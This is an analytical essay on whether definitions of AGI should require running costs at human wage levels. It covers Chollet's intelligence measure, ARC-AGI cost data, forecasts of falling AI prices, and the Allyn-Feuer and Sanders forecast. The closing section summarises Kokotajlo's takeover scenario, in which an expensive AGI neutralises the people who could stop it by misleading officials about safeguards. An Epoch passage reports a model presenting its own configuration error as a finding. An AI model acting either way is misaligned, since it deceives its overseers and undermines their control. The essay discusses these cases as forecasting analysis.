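Legg and Hutter quote four definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources, including an earlier version of Wang's. They suggest that this mention may be superfluous in the other three, so they presumably consider it wrong in Wang's.

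Wang's definition is not a cost condition, because an expensive system can also have less than it needs. AI Impacts' imagined machine, which costs ten billion dollars a year to run, couldn't test every possible molecule when looking for a new drug. If it adapted and found a good one anyway, it would meet Wang's definition, even though no ordinary employer would pay to run it.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, argues that a definition of intelligence should give slightly more weight to success at tasks, as we do when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This seems right, at least for AGI, because a system could adapt well with insufficient knowledge and resources and still be unable to do most human work.

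### What Chollet's formula counts

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, warns of another way to fake intelligence. He argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handle a new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could beat any human player, yet it would have almost no ability to deal with situations unlike those it had stored.

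Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With simplified symbols, the formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

- *ω* is the value placed on a task, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of that course.
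- *GD*, the generalization difficulty, is how far the solution goes beyond what the system started with and what its training examples required. It runs from 0 to 1.
- *P*, for priors, is the relevant information already in the system before training.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at one task, with *ω* × *θ* equal to 1, a single possible course of training for each, a *GD* of 0.5, and priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.4 units of experience and the second needs 0.9, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.5. Repeating what a system has already learned doesn't count against it. If a fast learner needs ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs all hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one.

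Computation doesn't appear in the formula. The first system could use a million times as much computing as the second and still score twice as high. Chollet acknowledges this and lists other kinds of efficiency that one could add, including the computation needed to learn a skill, the computation needed to use it, time and energy. Chollet left them out, judging that efficiency with information was the most useful thing for AI researchers to work on in 2019 and expecting the others to matter in specialised applications.

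So the best-known account of intelligence as efficiency doesn't directly support a limit on running cost. Later measures come closer. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's idea to living things by dividing the competence a system gains by the sum of the data, energy, development and time it requires. Adding these together requires converting bits, joules and hours into a common unit, and money is the obvious choice. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) instead divides the useful structure a system acquires by the energy it dissipates while learning. By this measure, a model that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero, however low its running cost, though the paper adds that this doesn't mean it has zero intelligence.

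One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. Chollet wouldn't object much, because he presented his definition as a useful guide for research and not as the only valid one.

### Cost beside score

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal.

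ARC Prize, the organisation that runs these tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It plots each system's cost per task alongside its score because, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, true intelligence involves solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources."

ARC Prize made cost a required part of its results in December 2024, when it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 with six attempts at each puzzle and again with 1,024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the six-attempt run scored 75.7% at $26 a task and the 1,024-attempt run scored 87.5% at $4,560 a task. The larger run cost about 900 times the roughly $5 a task that ARC Prize had paid people. It also scored lower than both of the people who tried the original private puzzles, who scored 97% and 98% according to *ARC Prize 2025*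 (2026).

The more expensive run cost $456,000 in total, compared with $2,680 for the cheaper one. It solved about 12 more of the 100 puzzles, so each additional solution cost roughly $38,000.

ARC Prize didn't think brute force explained this result, even though it looks like skill gained through extra computing. No amount of extra computing would have got such a score out of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. ARC Prize also said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. ARC Prize treated the high cost as a commercial problem that would probably soon go away.

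By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at 67 cents a task, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That is slightly better than o3's expensive run, at about 1/6,800 of the cost. This drop was much steeper than the general fall in AI prices. On ARC-AGI-2, the same model scored 72.1% at $2.74 a task.

The latest models score at or near the maximum on all three tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, tested in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3.

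Systems can now score well on small budgets too. ARC Prize runs a contest in which systems have to work offline on limited hardware. In 2024 it promised to keep a Grand Prize open until somebody produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24%, at 20 cents a task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the 2026 results, released on December 4, four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest chips for twelve hours. If each chip cost $1 an hour to rent, the run would cost $48.

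The most detailed cost figures for ARC-AGI-3 are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

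| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With o3, a better score cost far more. Here, the settings with the most reasoning cost the least in both columns, probably because better reasoning about a game leads to fewer wasted steps. Changing the harness also raised the score and lowered the cost without changing the model. Cost per task therefore measures the model and the software around it together, not the efficiency of the model alone.

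### Learning, computing and price

GPT-6 Astra learns the games with less experience than people need. At maximum effort with OpenAI's method, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way even after AI could finish the games.

Astra still costs more than people do. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed, or nearly $18 per completed game. The $17,332 spent on the maximum-effort run would have paid for more than 900 completed games, many more than the test contains. So by ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, Astra is as efficient as a human in these games if efficiency is measured in actions, but much less efficient if it is measured in dollars. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, but its stated reason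 is that the games are too limited to represent the real world.

Even the action count covers only part of Chollet's formula. It measures experience within the game but leaves out any useful knowledge Astra had already gained in training, which would count as priors. People also bring a lifetime of experience to a new game, and nobody has a good way to measure their prior knowledge and Astra's on the same scale.

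A system can also use few resources without being very capable. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The whole run cost 67 cents, but the model got more than half of the benchmark's puzzles wrong.

A model can also become more efficient at computing without becoming more efficient at learning. To fit a large model onto cheap hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of its values with only three bits each. This kind of compression makes a model cheaper to run, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model learn from fewer examples.

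Even the dollar cost of a finished run can be uncertain. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first put the cost of o3's expensive run at about $3,000 a task, then raised it to possibly $30,000. The current figure of $4,560 is based on the price of a later OpenAI model. OpenAI had done all the computing in 2024, but the estimates varied as much as tenfold because nobody outside the company knew what price to put on it.

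The measured cost of human performance also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize points out that it paid its players mostly for their time. If it counted only the energy their brains used, at the price of electricity, a person would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

The argument from exhaustive search is still a good reason to publish costs beside test scores. Programs that tried one combination of operations after another could once solve up to half of ARC-AGI-1, as ARC Prize notes, while GPT-4o scored 5%. Anyone who saw only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the search programs were more promising than GPT-4o.

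Preventing brute force is a weak reason to include a resource limit in the definition of AGI, because exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as problems get longer. Suppose a solution consists of 10 steps, each chosen from 20 possible operations. There are about 10 trillion combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second could try them all in under three hours. With 20 steps, the same computer would need more than 3 billion years. Whatever its budget, a machine that can do most human cognitive work must use a better method than trying every combination. Legg and Hutter are nearly right on this point, because a test that broad would not need a rule against brute force.

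Someone could still hold that a system is more intelligent if it needs less computing. The $1,000-an-hour system might then fall short of human intelligence because it uses too much. But that would justify a limit on computing, not on price, since a price cut wouldn't make the system more intelligent. If the company's engineers found a way to do the same work with a twentieth of the computing, the system would be more intelligent by this standard, even if the company still charged $1,000 an hour.

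## How long an expensive system would stay expensive

If a capable system becomes cheap soon after it first works, requiring cost parity with human labor hardly changes the date of AGI. A forecaster who requires it might say 2036 and one who doesn't might say 2035, and they would probably disagree much more about which tasks to count. If the system stays expensive for 20 years, the cost requirement could matter more than anything else in the definition.

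The length of the gap depends on three numbers. *C* is what the system costs to run for an hour's worth of human work, *w* is the wage for that hour, and *r* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the work costs *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup>, which equals the wage when

*t* = ln(*C*/*w*) / ln(*r*)

The table gives the gap for a wage of $25 an hour, the Future Fund's figure.

| Cost at the start | Costs fall twofold a year | Fivefold | 13-fold |
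|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 an hour | 5.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| $1 million an hour | 15.3 years | 6.6 years | 4.1 years |

The wait grows only with the logarithm of the starting cost. Multiplying that cost by 1,000 adds ten years if costs fall twofold a year, but only 2.7 years if they fall 13-fold. At the 13-fold rate, even the AI Impacts machine, at $5 million an hour, would reach $25 an hour in under five years. The $1,000-an-hour system would cost the same as an engineer paid $120 an hour in ten months.

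### How fast the cost falls

The best evidence that an expensive system would not stay expensive for long comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Over three years, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

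The cost of a given score falls more slowly over time, though, from a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the rate slows steadily over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold, the $1,000 system would reach $25 in about one year instead of 1.4, and the $1 million system would take about five years instead of 4.1.

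In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. A growing subsidy would affect the estimate, but a constant one wouldn't, because it would lower early and late prices in the same proportion. If developers charged their full costs at first and half of them two years later, a 169-fold fall in price would correspond to an 85-fold fall in cost. That is still about ninefold a year, and it would lengthen the $1,000 system's gap from 1.4 years to 1.7.

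*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. Using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers, Zhu found that prices adjusted for model quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. At that rate, the $1,000 system would take five years to reach $25. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased token use faster than token prices fell. If that continued, *r* would be 1 and an expensive system would never become cheap.

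Token use can't explain the whole disagreement, because Roodman and Bye's cost per question already includes token use. A likelier explanation is that they follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers 3,208 models, presumably including many that a careful buyer would avoid. An employer who compares prices should get closer to the 13-fold rate, at least for work that resembles a benchmark.

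Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into the models' training data barely changes the models' ranking, but it changes the rate by 0.49 log points a year. A shift that large could either shorten a five-year gap to three years or lengthen it to 15. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes figures from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Even the threefold rate would bring the $1,000 system down to $25 in a little over three years.

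### What the newest abilities cost

All these estimates are for things that AI can already do, but Toby Ord's analysis of METR's data suggests that the cost of the hardest tasks AI can do may be rising.

METR rates an AI agent by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Horizons have grown exponentially for years, and Ord asked whether costs were growing even faster. If an agent's horizon triples and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, its hourly cost stays the same. If the cost rises ninefold, its hourly cost triples, and the agent becomes less competitive with human workers on cost even as it becomes more capable.

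The METR chart behind Ord's figures shows the time horizon each model reaches on a given budget per task. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost. For each model, Ord marked the point where this cost was lowest and a "saturation point", beyond which spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by 1% or less. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest and $13 an hour at its saturation point. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer.

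Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, the practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend, which would show what is possible with a lavish budget.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* points out that models now do larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. A growing AI bill therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is getting more expensive relative to human labor. That happens only if models use more computation for work that a person would do for the same price.

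*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds no such increase in METR's data. For each model, it takes the completed tasks close in length to the model's horizon and divides the cost of the computation by the cost of a person doing the same task. For recent models the ratio is about 3%, and it hasn't risen as horizons have lengthened. Limiting an agent's spending to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slows progress, since the horizon still doubles about every three months.

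The post also explains why Ord's figures are so much higher. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needed a budget of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon of that length. The larger budget pays for successes on much longer tasks, which lengthen the measured horizon. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Across the models in the post, this overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Ord had warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were rough, and his upward trend depends heavily on two of them.

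The 3% figure is also biased, because it counts only successes, and agents tend to succeed on the long tasks that are cheap. Including failures makes some of OpenAI's early reasoning models look noticeably more expensive but changes little for most others. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one and half of all attempts fail, each success costs 6% of what a person would charge, excluding the cost of checking the work. So the Redwood post is more convincing about ordinary tasks near a model's limit.

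Ord's concern still applies to work beyond that limit, where a developer has to spend heavily for any chance of success. A definition that requires human cost on every task would require it on this work too. METR's expenditure horizon gives the concern some support, since agents beat people on small research budgets and lose on large ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the first results underwhelming, but adds that the newest models could change that assessment.

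### Cheaper and more expensive at once

The cost of any given ability can fall quickly while the cost of the newest ability rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, points out that every model in his analysis was among the best available when it was released, so the analysis couldn't show how cheap the same performance became later. In the reply's example, the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

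The cost falls as developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and teach models to reason more briefly, and as each generation of chips makes computation cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months.

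The formula can combine the two trends. Suppose launch costs rise threefold a year, because each new ability needs more computation than the last, while the cost of any existing ability falls 13-fold a year. An ability that launches in 2027 at $1,000 an hour reaches $25 an hour in the middle of 2028. One that launches in 2030 starts at $27,000 an hour and reaches $25 late in 2032. The gap between the two abilities grows from three years at launch to 4.3 years at cost parity, so the wait for parity lengthens by about five months for each year later that an ability launches. If costs fall only twofold a year, the same two abilities reach parity nearly eight years apart, in 2032 and 2040.

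The gap could also stop closing. Epoch AI notes in its reply that a model may need a minimum size to be a capable general agent, however well it is trained by a larger model, and that heavily compressed models seem more brittle. Benchmarks may also overstate small models' abilities, in which case costs would be falling more slowly for employers than the measurements suggest. These are good reasons to doubt the 13-fold rate for a system that has to do everything a professional does. But the rate would have to drop to about 1.45-fold a year for the $1,000 system to take ten years to reach $25.

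### The 0.4% forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, expected a much longer wait. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who had studied semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for Open Philanthropy's contest, whose definition required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took human cost to mean $25 an hour and also required the systems to be in large-scale use by 2043.

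They gave running costs only a 16% chance of falling below $25 an hour in time, assuming the necessary algorithms existed. They started from an estimate that the human brain performs between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. If a brain's work is worth $25 an hour, a machine that computed as much would have cost about $2.5 million an hour.

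Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve no more than about 100-fold within 15 years, which would bring the cost to $25,000 an hour. To reach $25, AGI would have to run on a thousandth of the computation the brain uses. They thought this was possible because brains evolved under constraints that engineers don't face, but they also thought AGI might need far more computation than the brain. They gave an 80% chance that the requirement was within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. If the requirement follows a bell curve of that width on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AGI needs a thousandth of the brain's computation or less is about 17%, very close to their figure.

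The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Ajeya Cotra used as a starting point for her own forecast, is at least 100,000 times lower, at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Centering the same bell curve on Carlsmith's figure raises the chance from 17% to nearly 80%.

The forecast also has no yearly trend for software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for efficient software only as one possible answer to how much computation AGI needs. If hardware improves 100-fold over 15 years, or about 1.36-fold a year, the fall from $2.5 million to $25 would take 37 years. At 13-fold a year, it would take four and a half years. Better software accounts for much of the difference, since Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score fell six times as fast as the cost of computing.

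The 16% estimate now looks much too low, though it is too early to score a forecast about 2043. GPT-5 could do some engineering tasks of an hour or two for $1.29, which shows that useful professional work doesn't require as much computation as the forecast's estimate for a human brain. A system that could do nearly all human work might still need far more computation than GPT-5 did.

The running cost was one of ten factors, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have gone well.

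| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down | 90% |
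| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Removing the cost factor raises the result to 2.5%. Removing robots as well, since most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, raises it to about 4%. If the question is only whether a capable system will exist, the growth of chip production can also be dropped, because one working system doesn't need a billion wafers of silicon, and the result rises to 9%. These recalculations are rough because each probability depends on the factors before it. For example, governments might regulate an expensive AGI less strictly than a cheap one.

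The price requirement cuts the essay's forecast by a factor of six but doesn't explain most of its pessimism. The contest's judges gave probabilities of roughly 10% to 45% for the same event. Even without the requirements for price, robots and chip production, the essay's forecast would be slightly below the judges' lowest figure.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the multiplication itself. A war over Taiwan would slow AI down, but AGI could still arrive by 2043, so peace isn't a required step. Christiano thought the 70% for war was really an adjustment for something that delays AGI, so a fair list would also include things that speed it up. He considered the automation of AI research among the most important of these.

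Sanders replied that the essay had never treated war as making AGI impossible. Each of these factors is the chance that no such event delays AGI past 2043, not the chance that no such event happens. For example, the essay estimates about a 10% chance of a severe depression within 20 years and a 50% chance that such a depression would delay AGI past 2043, which leaves a 95% chance of avoiding that delay.

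This answers the arithmetical part of the objection, because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but the probabilities themselves could still be wrong. If the technology were otherwise on course for 2033, a five-year delay wouldn't matter, so only a very long or badly timed delay would derail AGI. Yet the last five factors together imply a 62% chance that something derails it even after every technical step has gone well. That seems too high, especially with no allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

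Christiano also asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, since more computing power can often make up for worse algorithms. Sanders explained that it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. But if "realistic" excludes absurdly expensive systems, the first factor includes part of the cost requirement, and removing only the third factor would understate how much that requirement lowers the forecast.

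Sanders pointed out that plenty of people around the world would gladly operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, but hardly anyone employs them to do it, which suggests that the robot bodies aren't good enough. He also said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as AGI as smart as humans. Christiano seldom thought about dates for a definition as extreme as theirs, and preferred to ask about AI with the economic impact of a simulated human at a given price.

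### Whether price is the obstacle now

The formula starts from a system that can do the work but costs too much. Most current AI is cheap enough, but its work isn't good enough.

Epoch AI has tested this on its own jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, but at 65%, Epoch would have sent every piece of work back for revision if a person had submitted it.

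Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from and still produced a cluttered chart.

The next round, in November, used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities. Price played no part in this result, so GPT-6.2 Astra's work would have been unacceptable even if the model had been free.

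Epoch is one small research organisation, and its standards may be unusually high, but freelance work shows a similar pattern. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Progress has been rapid, and newer models may well have done better, but that agent still fell short on more than four-fifths of the projects.

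The quality of AI agents limits even buyers who hardly care about price. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that top AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and fail three-quarters of one group of complex coding tasks.

Poor reliability can also make a cheap agent expensive. *Agent economics* describes a hypothetical agent with a "half-life" of five hours, meaning its chance of finishing a task without a fatal mistake halves for every five hours of work in the task. On an 80-hour task the chance halves 16 times, so the agent needs 65,536 attempts on average to succeed once. At about $1,900 an attempt, a success costs $124 million, compared with $12,000 for a person to do the same work.

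Even if prices fell 13-fold a year, the agent would take 3.6 years to match the person's cost. If its half-life doubled three times, to 40 hours, it would need only four attempts, which would cost $7,600 in total without any price cut. METR's horizons have been doubling about every three months, so three doublings might take nine months. The example is extreme, because a real agent can often save its progress and correct a mistake without starting again, and checking 65,536 attempts to find the good one would be impractical. But it shows why improving an agent's quality can lower the cost of finished work more than a large cut in the price of computation.

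Price still matters for some work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, one of the most expensive models. They built their benchmark around fields such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect the best models to have the most effect. For routine work, a buyer can choose a cheaper model, though its output may need more correction. Saccocio and Thompson add that going from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step, so a system that is too unreliable today may become reliable but too expensive once developers find a way to improve its reliability with more computation.

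AI has already passed the quality test on one of Epoch's tasks, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work without having to wait for the price to fall. If other tasks go the same way, most will meet a cost condition as soon as AI can do them. The condition will then delay AGI only through the last and hardest tasks, where a developer may have to pay for enormous amounts of computation to get a good result.

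## What a system could do while it costs more than people

A developer might pay far more than a person's salary for an AI's answer if the answer is worth the expense. If this is rare, little is lost by leaving expensive systems out of a definition of AGI until they become cheap. But if an expensive system could transform science or help someone seize power, it might not count as AGI under a definition with a cost condition until after the events that people most wanted the term to mark.

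### The wage rule and the value rule

An employer replaces a worker with AI when the AI does the same work for less than the worker's wage. But AI is worth running whenever its results are worth more than it costs to run.

Suppose using AI for a job costs *c*, a person would charge *w*, and the result is worth *v*. If a suitable person is available, the buyer gains *v* − *w* by hiring the person and *v* − *c* by running the AI, so the buyer does best with the AI only if *c* is less than both *w* and *v*. If nobody can do the job, or do it in time, *c* only has to be less than *v*.

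For example, suppose a software fault stops a factory that loses $50,000 for every hour it stands idle. The repair takes two hours, which would cost $240 with an engineer and $2,000 with the $1,000-an-hour system. If the engineer is on site, the factory should pay the $240. If the only engineer who understands the software is on a ten-hour flight, waiting would cost $500,000, so the factory should use the system.

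Research often falls under the value rule for the same reason. If no mathematician has managed to prove a theorem, a mathematician's salary doesn't show what a proof is worth. But the buyer seldom knows beforehand whether the AI will succeed. If a $10 million attempt has a 5% chance of producing a new drug, the drug has to be worth at least $200 million to the buyer to justify the attempt.

The wage rule fits the "human-priced" sense of human-level AI that AI Impacts described. The value rule determines how much a system that is human-level in the any-cost sense could do.

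### A month of work for $720 million

Running 1,000 copies of the $1,000-an-hour system day and night for 30 days would cost $720 million. If each copy worked as fast as a human professional, the buyer would get 720,000 hours of work, or 360 working years. Engineers at $120 an hour would charge $86.4 million for the same work, so no company would use the copies for ordinary office work.

But a large company or a state could afford the bill, which is slightly less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average week of the third quarter of 2026.

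About 4,300 engineers working normal hours could do as much work as the system in the same month. If the system is only as good as they are, even a buyer who can afford it is paying an extra $634 million just to start immediately, avoid recruiting and let fewer people know about the project. A government might pay that in a war or a pandemic, but such cases are rare.

The $720 million is much easier to justify if the system can do what the available people can't. If the copies found a way to cut Anthropic's computing bill of about $40 billion a year by 2%, they would save $800 million a year and pay for themselves in 11 months. The company couldn't hire 4,300 people to look for that saving instead, because few people can do research at that level.

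The argument for counting expensive AI applies mostly to systems that are better than people, or better than the people available to hire. Many definitions based only on ability require a system just to match people, and a system that did so at $1,000 an hour might change very little.

### Good's reply to Bowden

In August 1962, the British scientist B. V. Bowden applied the wage rule when he said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Hans Moravec later applied it in much the same way to imitating a single person.

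The mathematician I. J. Good answered Bowden in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if someone could build one, "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

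Good meant double the cost of the ordinary machine, not double the cost of a person. If the ordinary machine cost 1,000 times as much as a person, the ultraintelligent one would cost 2,000 times as much. It would still be the better purchase, even though it would miss any requirement of cost parity with people by a wider margin than the ordinary machine.

To show this, Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build it. On those figures, the project would be worth funding even if its chance of success were one in a billion. The megakeynes is partly a joke, since it is more than the world economy produces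 in a century. Good added that the machine's value could be positive or negative, because it might make the human race redundant.

Good does not explain how he arrived at "double", and the evidence since then suggests that the factor depends on what the money buys. Running the same model for longer can bring little improvement, as it did for o3 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while better models have brought much larger gains. But the exact factor hardly affects the argument. Even if superhuman ability cost 100 times as much as ordinary ability, Bowden's remark would be a poor reason not to build it, provided that somebody could pay and the results were valuable enough.

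### Danger before cost parity

A reader of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's contest essay similarly argued that the forecast shouldn't require running costs to fall below $25 an hour, because an expensive superhuman AGI would already pose the existential threat that the contest was really about.

But the reader didn't explain how such a system might cause a catastrophe. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes several ways it could. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's abilities would cause both economic growth and the point of no return. But the two might depend on different abilities and would follow after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them at the same time.

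Cost is one reason AI might gain political power before it accelerates the whole economy. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Accelerating the economy may require AI that is cheaper than workers in many jobs, whereas a single very clever AI could be the power behind a political faction even at a million dollars a day. That is nearly $42,000 an hour, far more than any human adviser charges, but a year at that rate would cost only about half as much as the month of work by the 1,000 copies.

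In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over its country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour. It neutralises the people who might stop it, perhaps by helping to persuade officials that the safeguards are adequate, and the point of no return passes. The economy still grows fairly slowly at first, because the AGI costs too much for most work and needs time to get more computing power. Under a definition that required AGI to cost no more than human labour, this system would qualify only after it was too late to do much about it.

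Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. This shows that power can shift before growth speeds up, but those conquests took many people and two centuries, so they are weak evidence of what one expensive machine could do. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

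Kokotajlo considers the objection that major commercial uses of AI would probably come before the point of no return. He accepts that the market value of AI companies would be a better guide than GDP. So far the objection looks right about commercial uses. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo has since helped to found, put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually.

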